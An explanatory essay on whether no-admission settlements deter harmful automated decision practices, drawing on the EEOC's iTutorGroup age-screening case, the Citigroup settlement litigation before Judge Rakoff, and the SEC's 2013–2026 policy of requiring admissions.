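# Do no-admission settlements deter or entrench harmful automated decision practices?

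## What a no-admission settlement is and how it could change behaviour

In a no-admission settlement, the defendant agrees to payments or duties to end a legal case without admitting the allegations. Most US government cases against companies end this way, and some now concern automated decision systems, meaning software that makes or strongly shapes decisions about people, such as whom to flag, what to charge or who sees an offer. Agencies defend these settlements as a quick way to stop a harm and get money to victims. Critics argue that a company that pays without admitting anything has little reason to change and may treat the payment as a cost of doing business.

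iTutorGroup, an online teaching company, is a small example. In 2022 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the laws against job discrimination, sued the company over its hiring platform. According to HR Dive, a trade news site, the agency alleged that the platform automatically rejected women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, more than 200 applicants in all. One applicant gave her real date of birth and got an immediate rejection. About a day later she sent in identical details with a more recent birth date, and the company offered her an interview. The employment lawyers Karasik, Maatman and Schaller (2023), in *EEOC Settles Its First Discrimination Lawsuit Involving Artificial Intelligence Hiring Software*, treated the case as a landmark for AI. Seyfarth, a law firm, pointed out that the complaint described only a form that asked for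 a date of birth and software that rejected people on the strength of it.

In a settlement filed in August 2023, iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000, roughly $1,800 for each rejected applicant, but denied the allegations. It had already stopped hiring tutors in the United States, according to the EEOC's (2025) announcement. The announcement also described the people due the money as applicants "automatically rejected due to age", which the company never admitted.

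### The parts of a settlement

Every settlement starts from allegations, which the agency sets out, often at length, in a complaint or in the opening clauses of an order. However detailed they are, they remain allegations. *Admissions of Guilt in Civil Enforcement* (Winship and Robbennolt, 2018), a study of settlement practice across federal agencies, gives the example of a 2016 Federal Reserve order against JPMorgan Chase. The order described in detail how the bank had given jobs and internships from 2008 to 2013 to people referred by foreign officials and clients, but it contained no formal admission. There is usually no trial record behind such an account. In the 2016 fiscal year, 97% of the settlements that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, reached with public companies came at the same time as the charges.

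The payment can be of several kinds. A civil penalty is paid to the government as punishment, disgorgement is the surrender of profit made from a violation, and compensation goes to the people harmed. When Citadel Securities settled with the SEC in 2017 over claims that it had misled clients about the pricing of trades, it agreed to pay $5.2 million in disgorgement, more than $1.4 million in interest and a $16 million penalty. iTutorGroup's $365,000 was all compensation. These differences aren't visible in the headline figure, but they matter a good deal for deterrence, because disgorgement only returns the company to where it started.

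An injunction bars the company from continuing or repeating certain conduct. Affirmative duties require it to act, for example by writing a policy, training staff, testing a system or hiring an independent reviewer (an outside person or firm that checks whether the company is meeting the terms). iTutorGroup had to adopt anti-discrimination policies, run training and let the rejected applicants apply again. According to Akin Gump, another law firm, it also had to report to the EEOC which of those applicants it considered and with what outcome. Each of these terms is negotiable. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), a guide for employers, lists hiring efforts, letters of apology and outside experts among the rarer terms, and notes that no employer has to accept any particular provision.

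The remaining parts are the duration and the penalty for breach. According to AI Law Wiki's *ITutorGroup EEOC Settlement*, the duties ran for five years from the start of the settlement or three years from the date the company resumed recruiting. The consequences of a breach depend on which of two main legal forms the settlement takes.

An agency issues a consent order itself, with the company's agreement. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and consumer deception, largely works this way. It publishes the proposed agreement for public comment, along with a summary of the complaint (e.g. FTC, 2026). Its rules let the company state that it is signing only to settle and does not admit a violation. A company that later breaks the order faces civil penalties, but the government has to bring a new action to collect them.

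A consent judgment, or consent decree, is a settlement that a court enters as its own judgment and can enforce. The judge first reviews whether the terms are fair, reasonable and adequate and, in many cases, whether they serve the public interest. A judge's refusal to approve a Citigroup settlement on these grounds in 2011 set off the modern argument about admissions. After approval, the judge can punish a breach as contempt of court. iTutorGroup's settlement took this form. According to JD Supra, a legal commentary site, employers cannot keep the terms and amount of such a settlement confidential, because the parties file the decree in court.

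Judges nonetheless read consent judgments mainly as contracts. Winship and Robbennolt quote an appeals court's view that the statute behind the case should not guide how the judgment is read, because the government never proved that the statute applied. The wording therefore matters a great deal. A decree that forbade only a cut-off by date of birth would not cover software that guessed an applicant's age from a graduation year. The age discrimination statute might cover it, but the agency would have to bring a new case.

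### What an admission or a court finding adds

Companies care about the no-admission clause mainly because of follow-on suits, which are private suits over the same conduct as a government case. The value of a follow-on suit to the plaintiffs depends heavily on what they can use from the government case.

Under a rule called issue preclusion, a party that has litigated a point and lost usually cannot reopen it in a later case, even against a new opponent. In *Parklane Hosiery Co. v. Shore* (1979), shareholders had sued a company over a misleading proxy statement, the document sent to shareholders before a vote. Before their case came to trial, the SEC sued over the same statement and won after a four-day trial without a jury. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the company could not contest again whether the statement was misleading, even though it would have had a jury in the shareholders'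 suit.

The rule covers only issues that the parties "actually litigated" and that were necessary to the first result, so the shareholders in Parklane still had to prove that the false statement injured them, and by how much. The trial judge can also refuse preclusion where the plaintiff could easily have joined the first case, or where it would be unfair to the defendant, for instance because the stakes in the first case were too small to justify a full defence. Neither ground helped Parklane. The Court observed that private suits "typically follow a successful Government judgment", so the company had every reason to fight the SEC hard.

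A company that settles without admission avoids all this, since nobody has litigated anything. Federal Rule of Evidence 408 also protects it. Under the rule, as quoted in Indiana University's *Rule 408. Compromise Offers and Negotiations*, evidence of a settlement or of an offer to settle is not admissible "to prove or disprove the validity or amount of a disputed claim". Carolina Academic Press' *§ 14.03 Scope of Rule 408* (2018), a chapter from an evidence textbook, confirms that the rule covers completed settlements as well as offers. According to the committee notes, reproduced on the law study site Crushendo, the question of a completed settlement ordinarily comes up when a party has "compromised with a third person". A company that has settled with a regulator and now faces claims from its customers is in that position.

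This protection has gaps. What a company said or did in talks with a regulator can be used against it in a criminal case. The notes to the rule published by the U.S. Courts also discuss other uses, such as showing that a witness is biased. But a customer who wants to prove that the software did what the agency alleged will have to prove it independently, with little more than the agency's complaint as a guide.

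An express admission is less useful in a follow-on suit than a court finding, but more useful than no admission. It might count as evidence, or even prevent the company from disputing the admitted fact, though Winship and Robbennolt report that courts have not fully settled either point. Drafters can also weaken an admission in advance. *Admissions and Accountability in Civil Enforcement*, the two scholars' CLS Blue Sky Blog summary of their research on SEC settlements, notes agreements whose admissions open with the words "Solely for the purpose of these proceedings". Such an admission may help a victim very little.

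Winship and Robbennolt describe a range of options beyond simply admitting or not admitting. At one end, the company denies everything in the settlement itself, as the data broker ChoicePoint did in a 2006 consent judgment over FTC allegations that it had disclosed the records of 200,000 consumers. Next come settlements that disclaim any admission and leave the company free to say what it likes afterwards. Under a no-deny clause, which the SEC required from 1972 until May 2026, the company promises not to deny the allegations in public. Wells Fargo settled with regulators in 2016 over accounts that its staff had opened without customers' consent, "without admitting or denying" the findings, while its chief executive told Congress that he was "deeply sorry".

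In a settlement that includes admissions, a company can admit facts, violations of law or its state of mind. The rating agency Standard & Poor's admitted a list of facts to the SEC in 2015 and neither admitted nor denied the rest. Time Warner Cable admitted in 2014 that it had broken the communications regulator's rules on reporting network outages, but only for the purposes of that agency's civil enforcement. Companies resist admissions about state of mind most, because some private claims, such as securities fraud, require proof that the defendant acted knowingly or recklessly.

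For iTutorGroup, the three steps would have been admitting that the software rejected everyone above the age limits, that this broke the age discrimination law, and that somebody set the limits on purpose. The last step, intent, is harder to establish when the software is more complicated. The Justice Department settled with Elegant Enterprise-Wide Solutions, a Virginia technology firm, over allegations that it had posted AI-written job advertisements open only to holders of certain visas. The company could admit that the advertisements ran and still dispute that anyone intended the restriction.

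An admission can cost a company money outside the courtroom too. Insurance policies generally do not cover fraud or intentional misconduct, so a company that admits to either may have to pay without its insurer's help. An admission can also threaten its government contracts and state licences to offer financial services.

The effect on reputation is much less certain. Winship and Robbennolt draw on psychology experiments in which people tended to believe an accusation they had heard, and a later denial did little to change their minds. A large payment makes the accusation more believable. Eliot Spitzer, then New York's attorney general, said of Merrill Lynch in 2002, "You don't pay a $100 million fine if you didn't do anything wrong". On this view, an admission adds little to the damage the settlement has already done, and a frank admission may even repair some of it. But much of this research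 concerns apologies and trust between individuals, and Winship and Robbennolt leave open what the public infers from a settlement.

If an agency insists on admissions, more companies may refuse to settle, and each refusal takes staff time and risks a loss at trial. Ontario's securities regulator used to require an admission in every settlement, but it began to allow settlements without one because the requirement had made companies too reluctant to settle. In 2013, the SEC did the opposite and began to require admissions in selected cases.

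### The arithmetic of deterrence

Deterrence is the effect of expected sanctions in discouraging a company, and others like it, from a violation. In its simplest form the condition is that the probability of detection, multiplied by the cost that follows detection, must exceed the gain:

p × C > G

The figures in this example are invented. A company stands to gain $200 million from a pricing system that breaks the law, and an agency has a 25% chance of catching it. If caught, the company pays a $100 million settlement and then faces a follow-on suit worth $400 million. The suit succeeds 20% of the time without an admission and 60% of the time with one. If the agency insisted on admissions, it might be able to bring only half as many cases.

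| | No admission | Admission required | Admission required, half the cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a case | 25% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Settlement | $100m | $100m | $100m |
| Expected follow-on cost | $80m | $240m | $240m |
| Cost when caught | $180m | $340m | $340m |
| Expected cost | $45m | $85m | $42.5m |

The admission nearly doubles the expected cost, but losing half the cases cancels that gain. With these numbers, demanding admissions benefits the agency only if it can keep more than about 53% of its cases. The effect on willingness to settle, which is hard to measure, therefore matters about as much as the effect on private suits.

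Under either policy, the expected cost is well below the $200 million gain. Without an admission, the cost when caught is less than the gain, so the practice would be profitable even if detection were certain. With an admission, the detection rate would have to reach about 59% to make the practice unprofitable. At a detection rate of 25%, the cost when caught would have to exceed $800 million, four times the gain. By this calculation, disgorgement alone can never be enough, because the company keeps its profit whenever it isn't caught.

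It is fair to assume that the chance of detection is well below 100% for automated systems, because a rejected applicant sees only the rejection and not the rule behind it. The woman who applied twice to iTutorGroup found the pattern because she changed a single field and got a different result. Few people think to run that test, or are dealing with a system simple enough for it to work.

The formula is crude. It treats the company as a single decision-maker, though the managers who profit may have left before the company pays, and it ignores reputation. It also covers only the decision to start the practice. An injunction that actually ends the practice cuts off the gain from that day on, even if the expected payment was too low to deter it. A settlement can therefore fail at deterrence and still achieve remediation, meaning that the practice stops or changes measurably and the people harmed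 are made whole.

### Four ways to entrench a practice

A settlement can also fail at both. It entrenches a harmful practice when it leaves the practice in place or makes it more secure.

The plainest way a no-admission settlement could entrench a harmful practice is by putting a price on it. Before settling, the company faces an unknown liability. Afterwards it knows the amount, and if that is less than the profit, it can budget for the next settlement. In 2015 the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis, discussing a settlement in principle with the Justice Department, said that the company was not admitting liability and that whether it would change its behaviour "remains to be seen". Novartis soon retracted the implication and said that it would admit specific facts. Robert Weissman, president of the campaign group Public Citizen, has said of companies that sign such agreements that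 "they don't change". Both remarks show that the worry is reasonable, but not how often it comes true.

A settlement may also close the case before anyone has put the facts on record. This matters more than usual with software, because outsiders cannot see the code, training data and logs that contain the evidence. If the agency's investigators have read them but the public file contains only allegations, other regulators, plaintiffs in later lawsuits and the company's competitors learn little about how the system worked.

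A settlement can also, less obviously, approve a slightly altered version of the practice. An order that bans one input, or one use of a score, implies that other inputs or uses remain allowed. The company can adjust its system to fit the wording and tell customers and courts that it operates under a federal order. Because judges read the order as a contract, the company's argument that the altered system is allowed has some force, and a practice that was legally doubtful before the case may be safer after it.

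Lastly, the duties may reward paperwork. Policies, training sessions and annual certificates are easy to write into an order and to verify, and a company can complete all of them without changing how its software treats people. iTutorGroup's decree included such duties, but it also required a report on what happened to the applicants who reapplied, which measures an outcome.

Still, a trial is not always the better choice, because the agency may lose and get neither a payment nor an injunction. Mary Jo White, who chaired the SEC from 2013 to 2017, defended settlements by arguing that they brought relief close to what the agency could expect from winning at trial, returned money to victims sooner and freed staff for other investigations. Whether a particular settlement corrected or entrenched the harm depends on its terms, and six questions help identify the relevant ones.

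1. **Were the facts established?** A court finding or an admission of fact does this. In iTutorGroup's case there was neither.
2. **How did the money compare with the gain?** The $365,000 is public. What the company saved or earned by turning older tutors away is not, which is common.
3. **Did the system have to change?** An order can require a company to shut a system down, alter it or, in some FTC cases, delete the model behind it. It can also leave the software alone and regulate the people around it.
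4. **Who checked, and against what measure?** The checker may be the company, the agency, a court or an independent reviewer. The measure may be a completed form or a number that the system has to reach. iTutorGroup reported to the EEOC on actual applicants.
5. **What did a breach cost?** Contempt of court, a fresh penalty or a new investigation are very different threats, and a term that nobody enforces costs nothing to break.
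6. **How long did the duty last?** The written term is only the upper limit. Seyfarth notes that Executive Order 14281 directs the EEOC to modify or halt consent decrees that rest on disparate impact, the theory that a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful because it falls harder on a protected group. Explicit age limits like those alleged against iTutorGroup are a different kind of claim, but many complaints about scoring and screening software depend on that theory.

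## Citigroup's $285 million settlement and the court fight over admissions

The modern argument over admissions began with a mortgage investment that Citigroup sold in early 2007. Although nobody accused the bank of misusing software, the rulings that followed determine how far a federal judge in New York can question a government settlement on any subject. They applied to the New York judge who approved iTutorGroup's consent decree in 2023.

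### The fund and the complaint

The investment, Class V Funding III, was a collateralized debt obligation (CDO), a pool of debts whose income goes to investors who buy notes in it. According to Citigroup's (2011) brief to the court, 87% of this pool consisted of credit default swaps rather than debts. The swaps worked like insurance policies on slices of 49 other CDOs. The fund collected regular premiums and had to pay out if those slices failed. The other party to the swaps paid the premiums and profited from failure, a position traders call short. Because the fund was built from other CDOs, a fall in the housing market would hit its investors harder than the market as a whole.

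The pool was worth about $1 billion. According to the SEC (2011), Citigroup strongly influenced the choice of $500 million of the assets, then took a $500 million short position in those assets. The bank told investors in the marketing materials that an independent manager, a unit of Credit Suisse, had selected the portfolio, and it did not mention its own role or its short position. Brian Stoker, the Citigroup employee mainly responsible for the deal, wrote to his supervisor that the Credit Suisse unit had "agreed to terms even though they don't get to pick the assets". The deal closed on February 28, 2007, and the fund defaulted in November. About 15 investors lost nearly everything they had invested. Citigroup earned about $34 million in fees and at least $126 million on its short position.

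Citigroup neither admitted nor denied any of this. According to its brief, it would have argued at trial that it had warned buyers that it "may be expected to have interests that are adverse" to theirs, and that the buyers were hedge funds and asset managers with long experience of such deals. It also blamed the housing crash for the losses, because the assets it had no hand in choosing collapsed as well.

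The SEC charged the bank only with negligence, under two clauses of the Securities Act of 1933 that do not require proof that the defendant knew it was misleading anyone. This was odd, because the SEC's separate complaint against Stoker, which also charged only negligence, alleged that Citigroup "knew it would be difficult" to sell the notes if it disclosed its bet. Jed Rakoff, the federal judge in Manhattan who had both cases, remarked that the SEC had chosen the lesser charge "for reasons of its own". Citigroup's explanation was that the employees who wrote the disclosures had not known enough about the trading. Stoker's email fits that account badly, since he was responsible for the marketing materials and called the deal the trading desk's own trade. Negligence is easier to prove, and a bank facing many private suits will settle a negligence charge more readily because it does little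 to help investors prove fraud.

### What Citigroup agreed to

The $285 million consisted of $160 million in disgorgement, equal to the entire alleged profit, $30 million in interest and a $95 million civil penalty. Only the penalty left Citigroup worse off than if it had never done the deal. Leaving aside the interest, which compensates for delay, the settlement required the bank to pay $255 million on an alleged gain of $160 million. On those terms, such a deal is unprofitable on average only if the chance of getting caught is above about 63%, before counting private suits and reputational damage.

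Investors lost far more than Citigroup gained. Rakoff put their losses at over $700 million, based on the SEC's answers to him, and the campaign group Better Markets put them at $847 million or more in *Going to Court to Stop SEC Settlement with Citigroup* (2011). The full $285 million would have repaid about 41% of the lower figure. The SEC announced that all of it would go to investors, but the proposed judgment provided only that the agency "may" distribute it.

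The settlement also included an injunction against future violations of the same two clauses and three years of internal compliance requirements. A Citigroup committee had to review each new offering of certain mortgage securities, lawyers had to check the marketing materials, and a senior officer had to certify compliance each year, following an internal audit. Citigroup also promised not to use the penalty to reduce any damages it might owe in investors' suits.

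### Why Rakoff refused

Rakoff sent the parties nine questions, held a hearing, and rejected the settlement on November 28, 2011. In *U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission v. Citigroup Global Markets Inc* (2011), he found that it was not fair, reasonable, adequate, or in the public interest, and told the parties to be ready for a trial combined with Stoker's on July 16, 2012.

His main reason was that nobody had established any facts. Private parties, he argued, can settle without agreeing on what happened, because the plaintiff drops the suit. But the SEC wanted an injunction that the court would have to enforce, if necessary by punishing Citigroup for contempt, and a judge needs facts "established either by admissions or by trials" before granting one.

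This argument is weak on behalf of Citigroup, which had expert lawyers, wanted the judgment entered and later joined the SEC in appealing. Rakoff also had some information, from a detailed complaint and both sides' written answers. The argument is much stronger on behalf of the public. The SEC's lawyers told him that people could take the allegations to be true because Citigroup did not deny them. Citigroup's lawyer told him that the bank was not admitting them and was free to contest them in other suits, and an outsider reading the settlement could not tell who was right.

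A settlement could also include a partial admission. In 2010 Goldman Sachs settled with the SEC over a similar fund, in which a hedge fund had helped pick the assets and bet against them. Goldman did not admit fraud, but it acknowledged in the settlement that leaving the hedge fund's role out of its marketing materials had been "a mistake."

Rakoff also called the $95 million penalty "pocket change" for a company of Citigroup's size. The description is fair, since by Better Markets' figures Citigroup had taken in more than $20 billion in the previous three months, making the penalty less than half a day's revenue. But deterrence depends on whether the deal is profitable after the penalty, which has little to do with the bank's size. The securities law blogger Hamilton (2011) reported the SEC's response that the law does not let it set penalties according to a defendant's wealth. Robert Khuzami,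 the SEC's enforcement director, added in *Court's Refusal to Approve Settlement in Citigroup Case* (2011) that the agency could generally recover only the defendant's gain plus a penalty of up to the same amount.

That reply defends the SEC's conduct but concedes much of Rakoff's point. If a company can lose at most twice its gain, the SEC's sanctions alone will not deter anyone who puts the chance of getting caught below 50%. The ceiling also seems to have been less firm than Khuzami suggested, since Goldman had paid a $535 million penalty on a profit of $15 million. The SEC attributed the gap to the more serious charge against Goldman, which Rakoff found circular because the agency had not shown that Goldman's conduct was more culpable. Posner's *In Light of Citigroup Decision, SEC Chair Requests Authority to Impose Larger Financial Penalties* reports that the SEC's chair made this request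 soon after Rakoff refused to approve the settlement.

Rakoff's argument about enforcement was stronger. The SEC itself called Citigroup a repeat offender, and the agency had not tried to enforce this kind of injunction against any financial institution for at least ten years. Rakoff noted that Citigroup knew this when it agreed to the terms. An injunction against future violations adds little if the SEC does not go to court to enforce it.

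His remaining objection was that the settlement dealt a "double blow" to investors who wanted to sue. Without an admission or a trial, they could not stop Citigroup from contesting the facts, and because the SEC had charged only negligence, they would have had to prove intent even if the government had won. Citigroup's brief listed more than 20 pending suits over the mortgage crisis and explained that the board had settled without an admission partly to avoid weakening the company's position in them.

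An admission would have removed only one obstacle, however. Investors must also show that the misleading statement caused their loss, and Citigroup cited a series of rulings in which New York judges had dismissed similar claims for lack of proof of intent or causation. The settlement left the investors free to sue but gave them no additional help in doing so.

### The appeals court's standard

The SEC and Citigroup both appealed. On March 15, 2012, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, suspended Rakoff's order and Citigroup's trial date. It thought the SEC was likely to win the appeal because Rakoff had not given enough weight to the agency's judgment. Because both parties wanted the same outcome, the court appointed a lawyer to argue Rakoff's side.

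The final ruling, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *United States Securities and Exchange Commission v. Citigroup Global Markets, Inc* (2014), came on June 4, 2014. A judge who reviews a proposed consent judgment with an enforcement agency must now ask whether it is "fair and reasonable". If it contains an injunction, the judge must also ask whether the public interest "would not be disserved". Unless the record gives a substantial basis for answering no, the judge has to approve it. At a minimum, the judge should check four things:

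1. whether the settlement is lawful;
2. whether its terms are clear, including how the court would enforce them;
3. whether it resolves the claims actually made in the complaint;
4. whether improper collusion or corruption has tainted it.

The court dropped the older requirement that a settlement be adequate. That test, it reasoned, belongs to class actions, where a settlement usually ends the victims' right to sue. After an agency settlement victims can still bring their own cases, and where the law gives them no right to sue, the agency is "politically liable" for failing them. This reasoning is least comfortable for a statute like the FTC Act, under which consumers cannot sue and the agency's settlement may be the only remedy they ever get. (Antitrust settlements go through a separate public-interest review that Congress laid down by statute.)

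Rakoff's appointed lawyer conceded that the judge had not demanded an admission of liability, and the court agreed that he would have had "no basis in the law" for doing so, since that choice belongs to the SEC. The court also held that he could not require proof of the allegations as a condition of approval. In a settlement, each side gives up something it might have won at trial, and requiring proof would defeat that compromise. "Trials are primarily about the truth", Judge Rosemary Pooler wrote. "Consent decrees are primarily about pragmatism." The court left it to the parties alone to weigh risk, cost and likely outcome.

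A judge therefore cannot reject a settlement because the SEC should have brought a heavier charge, because the terms do not help private plaintiffs, or because the judge disagrees with settling without an admission. A settlement that barred victims from suing might still be rejected. Judge Raymond Lohier, concurring, would have told Rakoff to approve the judgment at once. He thought a modest penalty was no reason to refuse a settlement that passes the four checks.

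Under the ruling, the SEC decides what best serves the public, but a judge can still refuse an injunction that would harm the public and may ask for more information if the record suggests collusion. Courts will approve an ordinary settlement whose terms are lawful and clear. Edwards (2016), in *Of Truth, Pragmatism, and Sour Grapes*, slightly overstates the ruling by reading it as making the SEC the sole judge of the public interest. In practice, the ruling left agencies, rather than courts, to decide whether to require admissions. By the time of the ruling, the SEC had begun to demand admissions in some cases. The law firm Debevoise & Plimpton (2014) thought this change mirrored Rakoff's view but was not necessarily a response to it.

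### The case for settling

Numbers support the pragmatic argument. A New York City Bar Association report on the case estimated that the SEC settled about 680 court cases a year and took perhaps 15 to 20 to trial. If a demand for admissions led just 5% of the settling defendants to fight, the agency would face 34 more trials a year, nearly tripling its trial load. It would have to take lawyers for those trials from other investigations, whose victims never appear before the judge who insists on an admission. Khuzami made this point on the day the court refused to approve the settlement.

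The Citigroup terms also compare well with what the SEC could have won at trial. On Khuzami's account of the law, a complete victory would have brought $160 million in profit, $30 million in interest and a penalty of at most $160 million, or $350 million in all. The settlement secured 81% of that. Before counting the cost of a trial and the years of delay, going to trial would have produced more money on average only if the SEC had a better than 81% chance of winning the maximum. Rakoff disputed the ceiling, pointing out that the appeals court had assumed in an earlier case that agencies can also seek restitution for victims. If the SEC could have sought the investors' full losses, the settlement would compare much less well.

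Citigroup also argued that letting companies settle protects their shareholders. Goldman's shares fell by more than 10% in half an hour when the SEC sued it in April 2010 without a settlement in hand, while JPMorgan's were stable after it settled a similar matter in 2011. For shareholders who had no part in the conduct, this is a reason to allow settlements. But it can also support the critics. If a contested complaint can cut a bank's market value by a tenth, the threat of one should deter other banks more than a $95 million penalty does.

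### The Stoker verdict and the approval

The SEC's case against Stoker went ahead while the Citigroup appeal was pending. After a two-week trial, a jury found on July 31, 2012, that he was not liable. The SEC's *Brian Stoker Found Not Liable* (2012) reports that the agency did not appeal. The verdict is the best evidence in the episode for the pragmatic view, because the trial concerned the same fund and the same negligence clauses. Rakoff had ordered a single trial for both defendants, so without the appeals court's stay Citigroup would probably have faced the same jury. A verdict in its favour would have cost the investors the $285 million.

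The jurors did not think they had cleared the bank, though. In a rare step, they attached a statement to their verdict urging the SEC to keep investigating the financial industry, HuffPost reported. Better Markets' *SEC Gets Encouragement From Jury That Ruled Against It* quotes the foreman, Beau Brendler, telling the New York Times that Citigroup's behaviour was "appalling" and that he had wondered why its chief executive was not on trial. At least one juror, then, objected more to the choice of defendant than to the allegations. The SEC might have done better against Citigroup itself, but one interview is weak evidence for that.

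The private suits also ended in compromise. In August 2012 Citigroup agreed to pay $590 million to settle a class action over its exposure to subprime mortgages, while denying wrongdoing. So plaintiffs could win a large sum without an admission, although it is unclear from the settlement how much more they might have got with one. But these plaintiffs had bought Citigroup's own shares, and their claims differed from those of the 15 or so investors in Class V.

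On August 5, 2014, in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Citigroup Global Markets Inc* (2014), Rakoff approved the judgment he had refused almost three years earlier. He feared that agency settlements would now face "no meaningful oversight whatsoever", and wrote that the appeals court had left him "nothing but sour grapes". His footnotes contain more substantial objections, which the appeals court's ruling does not answer well. The appeals court had told judges to look out for collusion, but had not explained how anyone could detect it in a short record that both parties had agreed on. He also did not see how the SEC could be "politically liable" to victims when it is designed to keep politics out of its decisions.

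This case cannot show whether an admission would have deterred Citigroup or its competitors. Rakoff approved the original terms, so there is no version with an admission to compare them with. The SEC's description of the bank as a repeat offender suggests that earlier settlements had not deterred it, but does not show that admissions would have. Citigroup's later conduct is also a poor guide. The bank had appointed a new chief executive in December 2007 and replaced most of its board before the SEC sued. By then the CDO market had collapsed, costing Citigroup more than $30 billion, so the settlement's three years of extra checks applied to a business that had already shrunk for unrelated reasons.

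## The SEC's attempt to require admissions, 2013 to 2026

By the time the appeals court ruled in 2014 that only the SEC could decide whether to require an admission, the agency had been requiring them in selected cases for a year. Though not designed as an experiment, its record is the closest thing to a test of whether admissions change how companies behave.

### From the 1972 rule to the 2013 criteria

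The SEC adopted Rule 202.5(e) in 1972 because defendants were settling cases and then telling the public that they had done nothing wrong and had paid only to get rid of an overbearing agency. From then on, the SEC refused to settle with anyone who denied its allegations. It also treated silence as a denial, so a defendant who did not admit the allegations had to state that it neither admitted nor denied them. The rule did not prevent admissions, as Rosenfeld (2017) points out in *Admissions in SEC Enforcement Cases*, but the SEC seldom asked for them.

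According to Goodwin's *SEC Ends Long-Standing No-Admit/No-Deny Policy* (2026), a law firm's briefing, a defendant broke the no-deny clause in SEC settlements even by saying that it had not admitted the allegations, unless it added that it had not denied them either. The clause did not cover testimony, or arguments in lawsuits to which the SEC was not a party, so a company could always contest the facts in court against its own customers. If a company publicly denied the allegations, the SEC could only ask the court to cancel the settlement and reopen the case.

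In 2009, before he saw the Citigroup settlement, Judge Rakoff refused to approve an SEC settlement with Bank of America over its purchase of Merrill Lynch. The bank returned with a new settlement that included a higher penalty and a long statement of facts. It acknowledged that there was "an evidentiary basis" for those facts, which was something between denying and admitting them. Rakoff approved the new version but called it "half-baked justice at best".

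In January 2012 the SEC announced that it would drop the "neither admit nor deny" wording for anyone convicted of a crime over the same conduct, and later that year it did the same for defendants who had made admissions to another regulator. These first changes didn't require anyone to admit anything new. Rosenfeld, who had worked on the Bank of America case as an SEC lawyer, thinks the SEC mainly wanted to end the embarrassment of letting people who had pleaded guilty in one court stay silent in another.

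Mary Jo White went further in June 2013, two months after she became chair. The SEC would now demand admissions in some cases, and go to trial if the defendant refused. In a speech that September she described four kinds of case in which it might do so:

- the conduct had harmed many investors or was otherwise egregious;
- it had posed a significant risk to the market or to investors;
- an admission would help investors decide whether to deal with the defendant in future;
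- a clear statement of the facts would send the market an important message.

Almost any large case could fit one of these descriptions. White kept the choice within the SEC's discretion, and the commissioners never voted on the policy as a whole. Defence lawyers predicted so many trials that the agency would be overwhelmed, while lawyers for investors looked forward to using the admissions.

### Who admitted what

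In *An Empirical Study of Admissions in SEC Settlements*, Winship and Robbennolt examined the admissions the SEC obtained. They searched the agency's press releases, litigation releases and administrative orders from October 2009 to September 2017 for the words "admit", "admitted" and "admission". They then read the settlement agreements, because the SEC's announcements often only summarized them.

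For each agreement, the study recorded separately whether the defendant admitted facts, a violation of the law in general, a violation of a named provision, or a state of mind. It counted even a bare admission of fact. It excluded admissions with almost no content, such as a firm's acknowledgement that it was registered with the SEC, and proceedings that only added an industry ban to an earlier conviction or injunction. The search could not find settlements that dropped the "neither admit nor deny" wording without replacing it, so the study probably understates the effect of the 2012 change.

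They found 96 settlements, in which 65 companies or other organisations and 58 individuals made admissions. An earlier summary, *Admitting Wrongdoing to the SEC*, gave 99 for fiscal years 2011 to 2017. The SEC's fiscal year starts in October, so White's speech came at the very end of fiscal 2013.

| Fiscal year | Settlements with admissions | Organisations admitting | Individuals admitting |
|---|---|---|---|
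| 2010 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2011 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2012 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 2013 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 2014 | 16 | 10 | 9 |
| 2015 | 23 | 20 | 11 |
| 2016 | 27 | 15 | 19 |
| 2017 | 18 | 14 | 10 |

The policy had some effect, since 84 of the 96 settlements came after the speech and the two scholars found only 18 in the nine years before their main period. But the 2016 peak is a little misleading, because the number of organisations making admissions had already fallen from 20 to 15 and individuals made up the difference. The 27 settlements that year equalled only 4.9% of the SEC's new cases, excluding routine proceedings.

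All but one of the 96 settlements included an admission of fact. In 62, the defendant also admitted breaking the law, although only 23 named a particular provision. Fifty included an admission about the defendant's state of mind, most often only that the defendant had known certain facts. Defendants admitted recklessness in 18 settlements, and acting wilfully, intentionally or with intent to defraud in 19. In two, the defendants admitted only that a hearing officer had reached certain conclusions. Eight limited the admission to dealings with the SEC.

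Critics such as Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that there were too few admissions and that most covered only facts. Others accused the SEC of picking on individuals and small firms. The evidence for this is mixed. Defendants paid less than $1 million in 44 of the settlements, and 38 of those involved an individual. Yet seven of the ten largest SEC settlements with public companies between 2010 and 2016 included some kind of admission. JPMorgan paid $200 million in 2013 over the "London Whale" trades, in which one trader's bets lost about $6 billion, and admitted the facts in the SEC's order. Merrill Lynch paid $415 million in 2016.

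The size of a payment is a poor guide to how risky the admission was for the company. Four firms admitted that they had sent the SEC incomplete or inaccurate trading data because of computer coding and human errors. One of them, Citigroup, made its admission in 2016 after sending incomplete data for 15 years. A coding error in reports to a regulator is easy to admit because customers are unlikely to sue over it.

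Rosenfeld found this pattern across the policy as a whole, counting admissions in 57 enforcement actions up to February 2017. He concluded that the SEC typically got admissions from large financial firms in cases where it charged no individuals and where criminal charges or class actions were not a realistic prospect. It rarely got them in cases of deliberate or reckless fraud, especially from companies. He also found that the SEC treated similar cases differently without explaining why, and suspected that it often backed down when a company threatened to go to trial. He thought the agency should publish clear standards or consider dropping the policy.

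He put admissions at 2.7% of new cases over fiscal years 2014 to 2016, while the settlements Winship and Robbennolt counted come to about 4.5% of the same total. Part of the gap comes from their broader definition and from what each study counted. The two studies may also disagree less about fraud than they seem to. Half of the settlements in Winship and Robbennolt's list include an admission about state of mind, but 27 of those 50 involved only individuals, and admitting to knowing that a number was wrong is much less than admitting fraud. The studies agree on the main point, that White's description of the policy as "transformative" was not justified.

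### Later chairs

White's successor, Jay Clayton, acknowledged at his confirmation hearing that admissions could deter, but he wanted to avoid drawn-out cases. In *Admissions of Guilt to the SEC under Chair Jay Clayton*, Patti and Robau followed SEC cases against public companies and their subsidiaries from 2010 to 2020. The average number of admissions fell slightly under Clayton, and defendants had already made more of them in parallel cases brought by other prosecutors, including three of the five in fiscal 2020. Patti and Robau warn that the numbers are too low to show a clear trend.

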